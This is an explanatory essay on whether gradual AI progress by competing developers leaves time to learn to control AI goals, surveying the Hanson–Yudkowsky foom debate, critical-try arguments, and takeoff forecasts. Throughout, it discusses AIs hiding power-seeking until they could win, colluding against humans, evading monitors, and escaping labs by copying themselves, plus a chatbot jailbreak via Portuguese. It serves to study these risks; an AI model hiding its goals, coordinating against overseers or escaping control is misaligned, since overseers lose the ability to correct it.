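# Would gradual AI progress by many competing teams give people time to learn to control AI goals?

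## The argument that gradual progress leaves time to learn

Control of AI goals, which researchers also call alignment, is the ability to decide and check what aims an AI system pursues. Present methods are imperfect, and people have long disagreed about whether they need better ones before building very capable systems or can develop them along the way. The answer depends largely on how AI improves. If a machine could go from harmless to unstoppable within a week, people would have little time to learn. If ability increases gradually over years, in many companies at once, engineers might handle AI roughly as they handled cars and aircraft, by running the systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

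Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that AI will improve in small steps, with many competing teams staying at similar levels and no single system suddenly pulling ahead of the rest. He concludes that most work on controlling AI should wait until there are real systems to work on.

### Foom and the 2008 debate

Hanson's first opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist with whom he shared a blog. They debated AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, in blog posts through late 2008 and in person in 2011. They focused on "foom", a takeoff in which one small project's AI quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

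The scenario, as Hanson describes it, begins with a team and an AI that are both tiny by world standards. The team finds a big innovation in how the system is built. This improves the system so much that it and the team soon find several more innovations, each of which speeds up the search for the next. Meanwhile, other teams improve far less. Within hours to months, the system outdoes everyone else combined at some decisive task, perhaps stealing resources or improving itself, and then grows until it is effectively in charge.

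The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and thought takeoff was more likely to last minutes to years than decades or centuries. A project that went through takeoff alone would gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which its AI could take power from all humans if it tried. Bostrom allowed that several projects might be running, but Hanson reads him as expecting the gaps between them to resemble the years between one country's first nuclear weapon and the next country's, so that only the first project would matter.

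Anyone who believes this must conclude that people need to learn to control AI before the takeoff starts, and that the work has to begin now because nobody knows when that will be. Hanson doubts the scenario, but he called the inference perfectly plausible given the scenario in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview that the research group AI Impacts recorded in 2019.

In reply to Bostrom, Hanson asked how one project could innovate faster than everybody else combined, when everybody else is already trying. Better software may help a project write better software, but other teams can do the same. A project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a collection of separate skills, so a system that is good at most mental tasks would need thousands of good parts, more than one team could invent. He compared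 people who believe in "foom", the sudden takeoff of one project, to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and so pictures a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team astonished an audience of a thousand professionals by demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding, and it never came close to displacing its competitors. Hanson concluded that a few key insights need thousands of small ones around them, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead blamed low recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output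 feeds back into its own improvement. He has a point about the analogy, because a better mouse did little to improve the mind of the person designing the next one, whereas an AI that does AI research is improving the researcher.

### The case for waiting

Hanson made the positive case for his view in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). If AI spreads the way energy and transport technologies did, many suppliers will offer systems of similar ability at similar prices. Abilities will rise gradually, and no faster than customers can put them to use. People will mostly deal with problems as they arise.

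Hanson relies heavily on a comparison with organisations. Firms, cities and armies are far more powerful than any individual, and in his view smarter too, yet they remain largely under control. Outsiders manage this through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving every action or inspecting motives. Customers can leave, victims can sue, and other organisations can refuse to deal with them. Hanson sees no reason why these checks should stop working when an AI fills the same role. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. He concedes that an AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors, or ran an army and ignored its government, could do substantial damage before anyone cut off its resources. But he argues that people already know about coups and that their methods for dealing with them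 usually suffice. Owners also have a motive to be careful, because if they lose control of a system they lose its value, and liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders.

The comparison is better than its critics tend to allow. Other firms, courts and governments can check a firm that goes wrong because together they are much stronger than it is. The same checks would work on AI for as long as that imbalance lasted. Hanson expects it to last because other AIs will compete with any rogue system and advise humans. He has written that early systems will start small and weak and gain ability gradually, and that if they can keep the peace among themselves, people can use the friendlier ones to help control the others. Much depends on that condition, and it is the comparison's weak point. Yudkowsky holds that very capable AIs would cooperate with one another against humans, which Hanson finds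 quite implausible.

Hanson told AI Impacts that most things that go wrong in the modern world go wrong often and on a small scale, like car crashes, so engineers can study them. Designers of nuclear plants do imagine accidents that never happen, but they work from a particular design and can ask what follows if a certain pipe bursts or strut breaks. He doubted that anyone could do the same for a system known only by an abstract description, and he compared the attempt to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. Waiting also has a financial advantage, since money invested now buys more analysis later. He allowed exceptions, such as a weapon that two countries should agree not to build before either has built it. He was also content for perhaps a hundred people to keep thinking about AI risk in general terms, and he suggested a tracking system to alert everyone else when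 it was time to start working on the problem.

In that interview, Hanson predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks wrong. His argument about learning doesn't depend on that forecast. He advised dealing with concrete faults once they appeared in concrete systems. Such systems now exist, so by his own reasoning much of the waiting should be over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now also compare AI with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they place it alongside electricity and the internet, which can transform the world and still be "normal", and object to treating it as a separate species. Like him, they describe people and institutions adapting as the technology spreads.

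### Five premises

The conclusion that people will learn to control AI goals in time rests on five claims, so showing that foom is unlikely is not enough to establish it.

1. Capability rises in small steps.
2. Several teams stay close together.
3. Faults in AI goals show up in systems too weak to do great harm.
4. Remedies learned on those systems work on stronger ones.
5. Developers have the time and the incentive to find and apply them.

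Hanson has put most of his effort into the first. He calls the opposite "lumpy" progress, in which a few big discoveries account for most of the gains. He points to locomotives, where the best engine available improved slightly unevenly over time but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total improvement, and to academic citations, where the most famous papers collect a fairly small share. He accepted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but one in keeping with the previous seventy years of computing. Jumps in one narrow field also tend to average out over a wide one, and "mental tasks" is among the widest fields. Hanson has said he would have to take foom more seriously if a better architecture, meaning the overall plan of a system, made it ten or a hundred times better than its rivals, but not if the gain were only ten percent.

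The 2008 debate did not settle the second premise, but it produced a list of factors that keep competitors close or drive them apart. Teams stay close when information leaks between them, when they share technical standards, and when they buy inputs from one another, so that one team's success also benefits its suppliers. They separate when past wins make future wins easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when legal barriers keep them from sharing. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread to so many people because information leaked more easily, whereas the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added other factors, including recursivity. Even with small steps, a team that takes the same steps as everyone else, but faster each time, will pull away, and a three-month lead matters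 much more when the field makes what used to be a year's progress in that time.

Hanson argues least directly for the third and fourth premises, and his comparison with firms also supports them least. The taxi scheduler is an easy case because customers notice when the cars don't come. But a system with the wrong aims could do its job well for as long as that suited its aims, and no customer would complain. Like Hanson, the economist Roger Myerson looks to past technologies for guidance, but in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he urges people to try to understand AI's effects now, in case they discover the harm only when they can no longer avert it. Even finding faults early helps only if the fixes still work on the first critical try, the first time people depend on an AI's goals being right because they could no longer stop it.

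Hanson mostly infers the fifth from the owner's interest in keeping what he owns. His second premise complicates this inference, because the rivals who are supposed to keep any one system in check are also the reason its developer is in a hurry.

### Calendar time and learning time

Gradual progress, if it is also slow, provides calendar time, which is the months or years between the first AI systems worth learning from and those that nobody could stop. Learning time is the part of that period in which people study faults in AI goals, find remedies and apply them. How much of the calendar time becomes learning time depends on what people do.

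A developer might release a new generation of its model every two years, with staff spending twenty-one months making the next model more capable and three months looking for faults in its goals and repairing what they find. If four such intervals separate the first instructive model from the first unstoppable one, calendar time is eight years and learning time is one year. If competition from a rival leads the developer to cut the interval to one year, calendar time falls to four years. Learning time stays at one year if the developer keeps the three months of safety work, but falls to six months if it shortens that work in proportion, to six weeks. The developer could instead use pacing, which means deliberately slowing or pausing capability work so that safety work can catch up. Holding each generation back for an extra three months of safety work would extend the original eight years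 to nine and double learning time to two years.

Real companies do both kinds of work at once, so they split people and computing power between the two as much as they split time. Three months of work by a thousand researchers, helped by the friendlier AIs that Hanson hopes for, may well yield more than three years of work by ten people. But some of the work can't be sped up, such as finding a fault that appears only after half a year of use.

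Competition threatens both quantities. A developer that stops to study a fault loses customers and standing, while much of the benefit of a safer system goes to everyone else. Each developer therefore has a reason to race, going as fast as possible because its rivals are doing so. Racing shortens calendar time, and it undercuts the fifth premise by making safety work seem optional. Hanson's answer, that loss of control hurts the owner first, holds for damage that an owner can survive and pay for. In a catastrophe that affected everybody, the owner would bear only a small part of the loss, and no insurer could cover the rest. The companies' own statements give the objection some support. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that warnings from AI companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have grown to include suggestions that developers "pace the frontier", that is, coordinate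 to slow the advance of the most capable systems. A company that felt free to take all the time it needed would have less reason to want its rivals to slow down too. Alexander rejects the cynical view that the warnings are a scheme to raise share prices or capture regulators, partly because the same people were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

The competition objection doesn't depend on foom. Hanson could be right that no single project will outgrow the world and still be wrong about how much time people will have. Ten companies might run a few weeks apart, each release slightly better than the last, and all of them might go from useful to unstoppable in eighteen months. Hanson expects a longer transition, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to him, quotes his estimate of roughly a decade. At the imaginary developer's rate of three months in every twenty-four,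 a decade would include fifteen months of safety work.

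## Arguments about whether weak systems can teach us about strong ones

Extra years help only if what people learn in them still applies to later systems. Hanson's case therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, that faults show up early and that remedies carry over. Researchers can now test both in experiments, and they can also study some real failures in released systems. The arguments about these premises are older than most of that evidence, and they affect how much anyone can conclude from it.

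### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can test an AI's goals under the conditions that matter. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into two periods, Before and After the point where a system, or a group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. If a test fails Before, developers can try again, but they can't recover from a failure After. Developers therefore have to get the goals right using evidence from Before, and hope that it still holds After.

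Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would abuse his power as dictator of the country by first making him mock dictator of a town. They argue that his good behaviour in the town would reveal little about how he would rule the country, because he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job. A real army would give him very different options.

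Defenders of the book argue that it makes no difference how fast an AI's power grows. They compare gradual AI progress to a ruler giving his general one new soldier a day and feeling safe because the army grows slowly. One day the army is large enough for a coup, and until then the ruler has seen only how the general behaves when a coup would fail.

A developer might try to close the gap between weak and strong systems by tricking a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and then training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems that developers can still fool, and that hearing about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Alternatively, researchers might learn to read an AI's internal state and reproduce in the laboratory the state it would enter when it had a real opportunity to seize power. They would need a theory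 of how AI minds work and change as they grow more capable, and that theory would get its first full test only once an AI could actually seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests, yet would still have failed anyone who used it to send cargo to the stars at close to the speed of light. The signs that the theory was flawed were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

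Conditions do differ between testing weak systems and using strong ones, but they always differ somewhat between a test and real use, and a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The difference matters more here because an AI that wanted power would gain nothing by trying to seize it while it was bound to lose. It would therefore behave just like an AI that didn't want power, and no test of behaviour alone could tell the two apart.

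One alignment researcher answered that there will be many generations of Bobs, rather than a single Bob who goes straight from the town to the capital. They will start as interns, go on to manage teams of other Bobs, and may one day run a real town and then a province. For the disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought it much more likely that people would see failures of growing size, and that if things still ended badly, it would be because people had many chances to prevent it and failed each time. An AI might even try to seize power early, with a one-in-ten chance of success, if it expected a stronger successor with different goals to replace it.

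This argument supports the premise that most faults show up early, but it gives less support to the premise that remedies carry over. People repair the faults their monitoring catches, then improve the monitoring. However often they repeat this, they won't test the monitoring on a system that could win against them until the end, when a single missed fault may be enough for the system to win.

### The argument from continuity

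Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, has made a more general case that people can learn from weaker systems. He argues that if the important abilities change continuously, there must be systems between harmless and unstoppable. Some will be a little better than humans in one field but still bad at planning a takeover. Others will tend to deceive people but do it badly.

In Kulveit's example, developers train a large model and keep measuring it on "tripwires", tasks that would reveal an attempt at deception. The model can't go from hopeless at deception to undetectable in one step of training, so at some point the developers should catch it making clumsy attempts. They could then test remedies on it, use it to convince sceptical colleagues, and slow down or stop if the measurements started rising steeply. They might also learn to control a system about as capable as themselves and then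 use it to help control the next one.

Kulveit doesn't think continuity solves the problem. He can imagine people controlling individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world. His argument also leaves open how long AI systems would remain clumsy at deception. Progress can be continuous and still fast, and a stage that lasts three weeks is much less useful than one that lasts three years.

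The way developers respond to faults can also leave them with less evidence to learn from. Some researchers describe a loop in which a company notices a fault but underinvests in fixing it until it hurts the product. By then the company relies on the model too much to stop using it, so it applies a patch that makes the fault rarer without removing the cause. The remaining faults are harder to detect, and the company moves on to a more capable model. Tripwires help here only if someone is prepared to stop when one is triggered.

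### The dispute over the book

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that the two rely on a claim they never defend. They say that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Collier thinks this is fatal only if present systems are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks people will have "more than one shot at the goal". She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent plenty of time between the two.

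Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He denied that the argument needs foom, because the AIs in the book's disaster story can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control. He also said that MIRI considers present work insufficient, not irrelevant. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth with time for only one attempt to deflect it, engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still have only one attempt. Harms agreed that a long period with weaker AIs would be valuable, and compared it to fighting easy enemies in a video game before the boss. But he considered this practice on "related goals that are likely easier", not extra attempts at the real goal.

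In the discussion under Harms's essay, Collier withdrew what she had said about foom but kept her objection. She doubted that every superintelligence would be able to take over the world, because success also depends on how people and other AIs respond, and on slow work such as laboratory experiments in biology. There could be a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but still can't take over. She claimed only that gradual progress might make people safe, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no existing plan can work. Harms accepted that their book doesn't prove that disaster is certain.

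The width of Collier's range matters more to Hanson's argument than the dispute over foom does, because a wider range lets people practise on more capable systems while mistakes are still survivable. Neither side had a way to measure how wide the range is.

They also disagreed about what past failures show. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and how users found in 2024 that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the training. The book's defenders think safeguards typically work in the conditions people thought of and fail in others. Collier replied that companies had fixed most of the important failures she could think of, or could have with a little work, and that several had come from the companies' own incentives. She therefore saw more reason to fear that people will mishandle the problem through power-seeking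 or laziness than that it is technically too hard. If she is right, the weak point in Hanson's case is the fifth premise, about developers' time and incentives.

Other critics of the book went further than Collier and denied that there would be a critical try. They expect AI systems to take on more of the world's work and decisions over many releases, without any single system taking over. No release would need to be perfect, because people could see how each one failed and fix the next. They compared this to genetic engineering that made each generation slightly more able, until engineered people held most of the important positions without a coup.

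But people can face a first critical try even if progress is gradual and spread across many systems. It requires only that they lose the ability to correct what they have released, which can happen gradually and may go unnoticed. As companies and investors come to depend on AI, stopping it gets more expensive every year, and the last chance to stop it may pass well before anything goes visibly wrong.

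The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, when AI is between human level and strong superintelligence. In a part of his review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he describes humans first trying to control an AI slightly below general human ability. If they succeed, they and that AI together try to control the next, more capable one, and so on. People would have a lot of AI labour to help them at each step, and a much better idea of what the first superintelligence would be like. He therefore thinks it is misguided to say that a gradual approach has little value just because the last step allows no second attempt. He also thinks an AI with somewhat wrong goals might be cautious enough to prefer a deal with humans to a risky takeover attempt.

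Defenders of the book expect the ladder to fail. An AI asked to solve the problem might admit that it was stumped, produce nothing useful, mislead its users by being confidently wrong, or understand that helping was against its interests. A cautious AI might well reject a deal because it judged taking control safer than leaving it with humans, who could always build a less cautious rival. If each AI helps to check the next, an early error can also spread to later ones. But the fact that these failures are possible doesn't show that one must happen at some step, and MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that all the work done with AI help would fall short.

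In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a step. He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods in today's world would kill everyone. But the conclusion that any superintelligence will do so also requires that nothing that changes before then will make a difference, including more powerful AI assistants and researchers with years more experience of AIs misbehaving. He found almost no argument for this in the book. A review in Lawfare similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as a question the book leaves open. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Shlegeris doesn't say which changes he expects to help. Mowshowitz also thinks that the progress people now call slow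 is still so fast that they will effectively get one chance, though with many clear warnings first. Yet he calls the time AI is spending between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein a major source of hope, because people can do a lot with years or even months if they use them well.

### Four ways to lose control

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the moon by practising in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to the real one. He places the first critical try at the first point when AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four kinds of such advantage. The last column of the table applies his analysis to a world with many teams at similar levels.

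| Kind of advantage | Who could take power | What many teams do to the first critical try |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from any other | Remove it, while every lead stays small |
| Coordination | A group of AIs that are able to act together | Postpone it, while people can keep the AIs from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power separately within a short time | Only change its form |
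| Long-term correlation | Several AIs that seek power separately over a long time | Remove it, if people repair each failure before the next |

Having many teams helps most against a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should try never to let a single AI gain one, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Rivals with similar systems add to that strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AI at an imaginary level 30 might dominate a world at level 15 but not rivals only slightly behind it. The protection from rivals fails if one AI can copy or improve itself fast enough to gain a large lead, which Hanson doubts will happen.

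A coordination advantage is harder to prevent than a unilateral one, partly because preventing a unilateral one may require help from other AIs. People may need a superhuman AI to defend their networks against a superhuman hacker, or a second AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't follow. The more people depend on some AIs to restrain others, the more power the AIs have as a group. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on humans, on tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and on technology that favours the defender. People could also deny AIs the private channels they would need to make a joint plan. He thinks this could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts that it would hold against much stronger ones working in settings that humans don't understand.

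Even if AIs can't communicate with each other, many could still try to seize power at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could make an attempt more attractive to many of them at once. So could seeing one AI try, because others might join in for a share of the gains, or might fear that their own chances would be worse once humans had dealt with the first. Adding teams doesn't remove this danger. An attempt would then depend on how many systems react in the same way to the same event, rather than on one system's goals, and more systems could make the first move.

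People have more chance to respond when failures are spread over a longer period. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI does the same in another. Six months may be enough to shut down the first AI, learn how it escaped and warn every other developer. This case best fits Hanson's expectation that problems will be frequent, small and correctable. But correction depends on each developer acting on other developers' accidents, and a developer that is racing has reasons to delay.

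Hanson's claim that AIs can check one another is therefore partly right. Having many teams can stop any one AI from taking over alone, which is a substantial gain. But people still have to get AI goals right, because the AIs that do the checking must be willing to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about schemes in which several superintelligences police each other, since people would get only one try at the scheme. Hanson's comparison with human organisations has the same problem. Carlsmith observes that no person today could take over the world alone, and asks how much of our comfort about what groups of people could do together rests on their motives and how much on other obstacles. An army could often overthrow its government, but doesn't partly because many soldiers wouldn't want to.

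A group of AI checkers is much safer than a single AI if their faults are independent. Suppose a takeover would succeed only if five AIs all turned against humans, and each has a 20 percent chance of having goals that would lead it to do so. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five have such goals is about 0.03 percent. If the five teams used the same flawed training methods, it could be as high as 20 percent. Competing teams hire from one another and copy one another's methods, which keeps them close together and so prevents a unilateral advantage, but also makes their systems more likely to share faults.

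### Ten faults and twice the time

An invented example shows how much the invisible faults matter. Suppose that AI goals have ten faults, nine of which show up in weak systems. In each year of learning time, researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing each of the nine, independently of the others. The tenth doesn't show up until a system is strong enough to take over. Each fault still present at the first critical try has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

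| Learning time | Faults left, on average | Chance of repairing all nine visible faults | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.25 | 8% | 50% |
| 4 years | 1.56 | 56% | 71% |
| 8 years | 1.04 | 97% | 79% |

Doubling the time from two years to four helps a great deal, so a rivalry that cut it from four years to two would do great damage. Doubling it again to eight years helps much less. No amount of time raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe above 80 percent, because the tenth fault always remains. If that fault were certain to be fatal, the last column would read zero in every row, even though the researchers would be finding and repairing faults just as fast and would have every reason to think things were going well.

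Much of the disagreement about gradual progress is about fatal faults that trial and error can never find. Some researchers think that the benefit of trial and error levels off quickly, and that it would be a miracle if there were no such faults. They put their hopes in mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI, which could reveal a fault before it had any effect. Others reply that nobody knows whether such faults exist, and that the tools also take time to build.

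Kulveit's argument suggests a different assumption, that the tenth fault becomes visible before the end. Suppose it shows up in the last quarter of the period, when systems are strong but people can still stop them, and researchers then have the same even chance per year of finding it. The chance of repairing all ten faults is only 2 percent with two years of learning time, 28 percent with four, and 72 percent with eight. Under this assumption, extra time helps with every fault, provided some of it falls in the last quarter.

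### Research that needs the strongest systems

That condition leads to an argument against slowing down. If researchers can study the most important faults only in the most capable systems, then delaying those systems also delays the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the argument before answering it. Researchers need strong systems to study because they often can't rely on results from weaker ones. Capable AIs can also do some of the research themselves, as OpenAI proposed in its plan for an automated alignment researcher at about human level. If both points are right, a year of delay may give people much less than a year's worth of additional knowledge.

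MacAskill takes this possibility seriously. He has changed his mind several times about whether faster progress now is good or bad, and has leaned towards thinking it mildly good. One reason is that society would recognise the problem sooner. Another is that AI would go through the dangerous stage more slowly if it reached that stage while computing power was still scarce.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster development leaves less time to learn even if research does depend on the strongest systems. If development goes twice as fast, a new generation replaces each old one in half the time, so researchers have half as long with systems at every level of ability, including the highest. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety work. Much of that work consists of tests for dangerous abilities or wrong goals, and these tests are of little use to a developer under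 too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them.

Their answer is correct for a slowdown that stretches every stage equally, but a delay can also fall mostly at the beginning or the end. In one version of the ten-fault example, the tenth fault appears only in the last six months of a two-year period. Adding two years at the start, while systems are weak, raises the chance of repairing all ten faults from 2 percent to 16 percent. Spreading the extra time evenly raises it to 28 percent, and adding it all at the end raises it to 46 percent. A developer would therefore do best to save its delay for the strongest systems it could still stop. But it would have to recognise those systems when it had them, and it would be holding back just when a rival a few weeks behind had the most to gain by going ahead.

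## Growth models and forecasts of how long the period would last

The ten-fault example used periods of two, four and eight years to keep the arithmetic easy. Serious estimates of how long AI will take to transform the world run from less than a year to several decades, and most people who make them expect gradual progress.

Progress can be gradual, with no sudden jumps, and still take only a short time. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the progress in one of these estimates to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

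The speed of AI progress is also one of the main things experts disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two guests, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, disagreed about how fast capability would arrive and whether people could recover from failures, though they agreed about the present state of the technology and how bad human extinction would be.

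### Hanson's decade

According to AI Impacts' summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Three months and three years both count as moderate on that scale, but three years would give people much more time to learn to control AI goals.

Hanson based his own estimate of roughly a decade on economic history. World output now doubles about every fifteen years. He counted three earlier changes to a much faster rate of growth, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. If the pattern continues, sometime in the next few centuries the economy will take about ten years to shift to doubling every few months or faster. He thought AI was the most likely cause, and that another such change might follow within a year or two. He also thought ten years was plenty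 of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with their goals.

Hanson's calculation uses past growth rates and nothing specific to AI, so his forecast depends on the next transition resembling the earlier ones. Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's worries, objected in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that he couldn't tell when this kind of extrapolation is justified. He argued that people judging whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction would use what they know about bombs, not the pace of past economic change. He wanted to reason about AI in the same way, from what it could do.

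Hanson replied that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating the rate. Shapira answered that fairly simple designs probably exist for an AI that could plan its way to almost any outcome, so he saw no reason why reaching one should take long. That doesn't provide an estimate, so Hanson's complaint stands. But three transitions are very few to fit a pattern to. Even if the pattern holds, it predicts how long the whole economy takes to change, and people could have much less time than that to correct an AI's goals.

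### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined AI takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People could check this definition against statistics. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate.

Christiano expected takeoff to be slow in this sense because a slightly worse AI should exist before an incredibly powerful one, and people would already be using the weaker one to transform the economy. He thought it would probably take years to get from AI that could raise growth to around 50 percent a year to AI that could raise it to 100 percent. His argument depends on developers trying to make AI useful, since qualities people deliberately work on tend to improve smoothly.

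History mostly supports the prediction of gradual change. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the industrial revolution was gradual by this standard.

But a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can still leave little time. If the doubling time fell at a steady percentage rate from fifteen years to three months over Hanson's decade, world output would complete its first four-year doubling after about five years. Its first one-year doubling would begin about fourteen months later.

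Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a published exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought weaker AI would have little effect on output because other things hold the economy back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little to speed up vaccination when approval and distribution take most of the time.

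He agreed that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but doubted that the predecessor would give much warning. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would still have good reason to behave, but it might be followed only two hours later, in his example, by one that could hide everything and so had good reason to misbehave. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have had almost none of its effect on the world. Christiano replied that companies are trying to make AI useful, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness.

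Since 2021 companies have built very large businesses on AI systems too weak to take over, much as Christiano would have predicted. But world output has not come close to doubling in four years, and it may be a poor guide to what AI can do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains why by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1 percent of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent a year. Total output grows by 6 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second, 42 percent in the third and 113 percent in the fourth. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Anyone who waited for unusual growth figures before starting work on AI goals would have about two years left.

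### Davidson's three years

Tom Davidson estimated the length of this period from what goes into making AI, in a report he released in January 2023 while working at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. His model's median estimate was that it would take three years to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He expected AI that greatly surpasses humans to follow one to twelve months after that.

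The model measures progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that use it. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He had little evidence for this figure and allowed for anything from ten to a billion times. He then simulated how quickly the largest training run would grow by that factor as investors spent more and AI took over more of the research on algorithms and chips.

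One of his calculations, which Alexander reproduces, shows how AI research could speed up so much. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI reaches human level, researchers will have found the easy ideas, so the next doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But a developer with enough computing power to train such an AI in four months could use a tenth of that power to run about 100 million copies. If the copies could all work at once, they would finish within a month.

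In practice many of the copies would have to wait for training runs to finish or for factories to make chips. Davidson represented this with the economic parameter ρ (rho), which measures how well one input can replace another. He set it at −0.5, a value at which the tasks AI can't do limit total output. In a simple model with that value, unlimited AI labour on a share *s* of the tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − *s*)², if effort on the other tasks stays the same. The limit is fourfold when AI can do half the tasks and a hundredfold when it can do nine-tenths. These bottlenecks slow progress for most of the period and then weaken quickly near the end, when people would have the strongest systems to study.

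Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. Alexander tried changing them in an online version and found that he could easily shift the forecast dates but had trouble removing the acceleration. It disappeared if he assumed that extra researchers working in parallel add almost nothing, or that bottlenecks dominate completely. It also disappeared under a "conservative" group of settings, for reasons he couldn't identify. The model can't represent a new kind of AI that works much better than present methods, which is what MIRI's researchers fear. Such an AI could make a takeoff much shorter than three years.

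### When AI does the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has focused on how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the period into three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

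In an earlier version, the group estimated how long human researchers would need for each stage without AI help, then divided by the expected speed-up from AI. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If people would need three years for a stage and AI makes the work go five times as fast, the stage takes about seven months.

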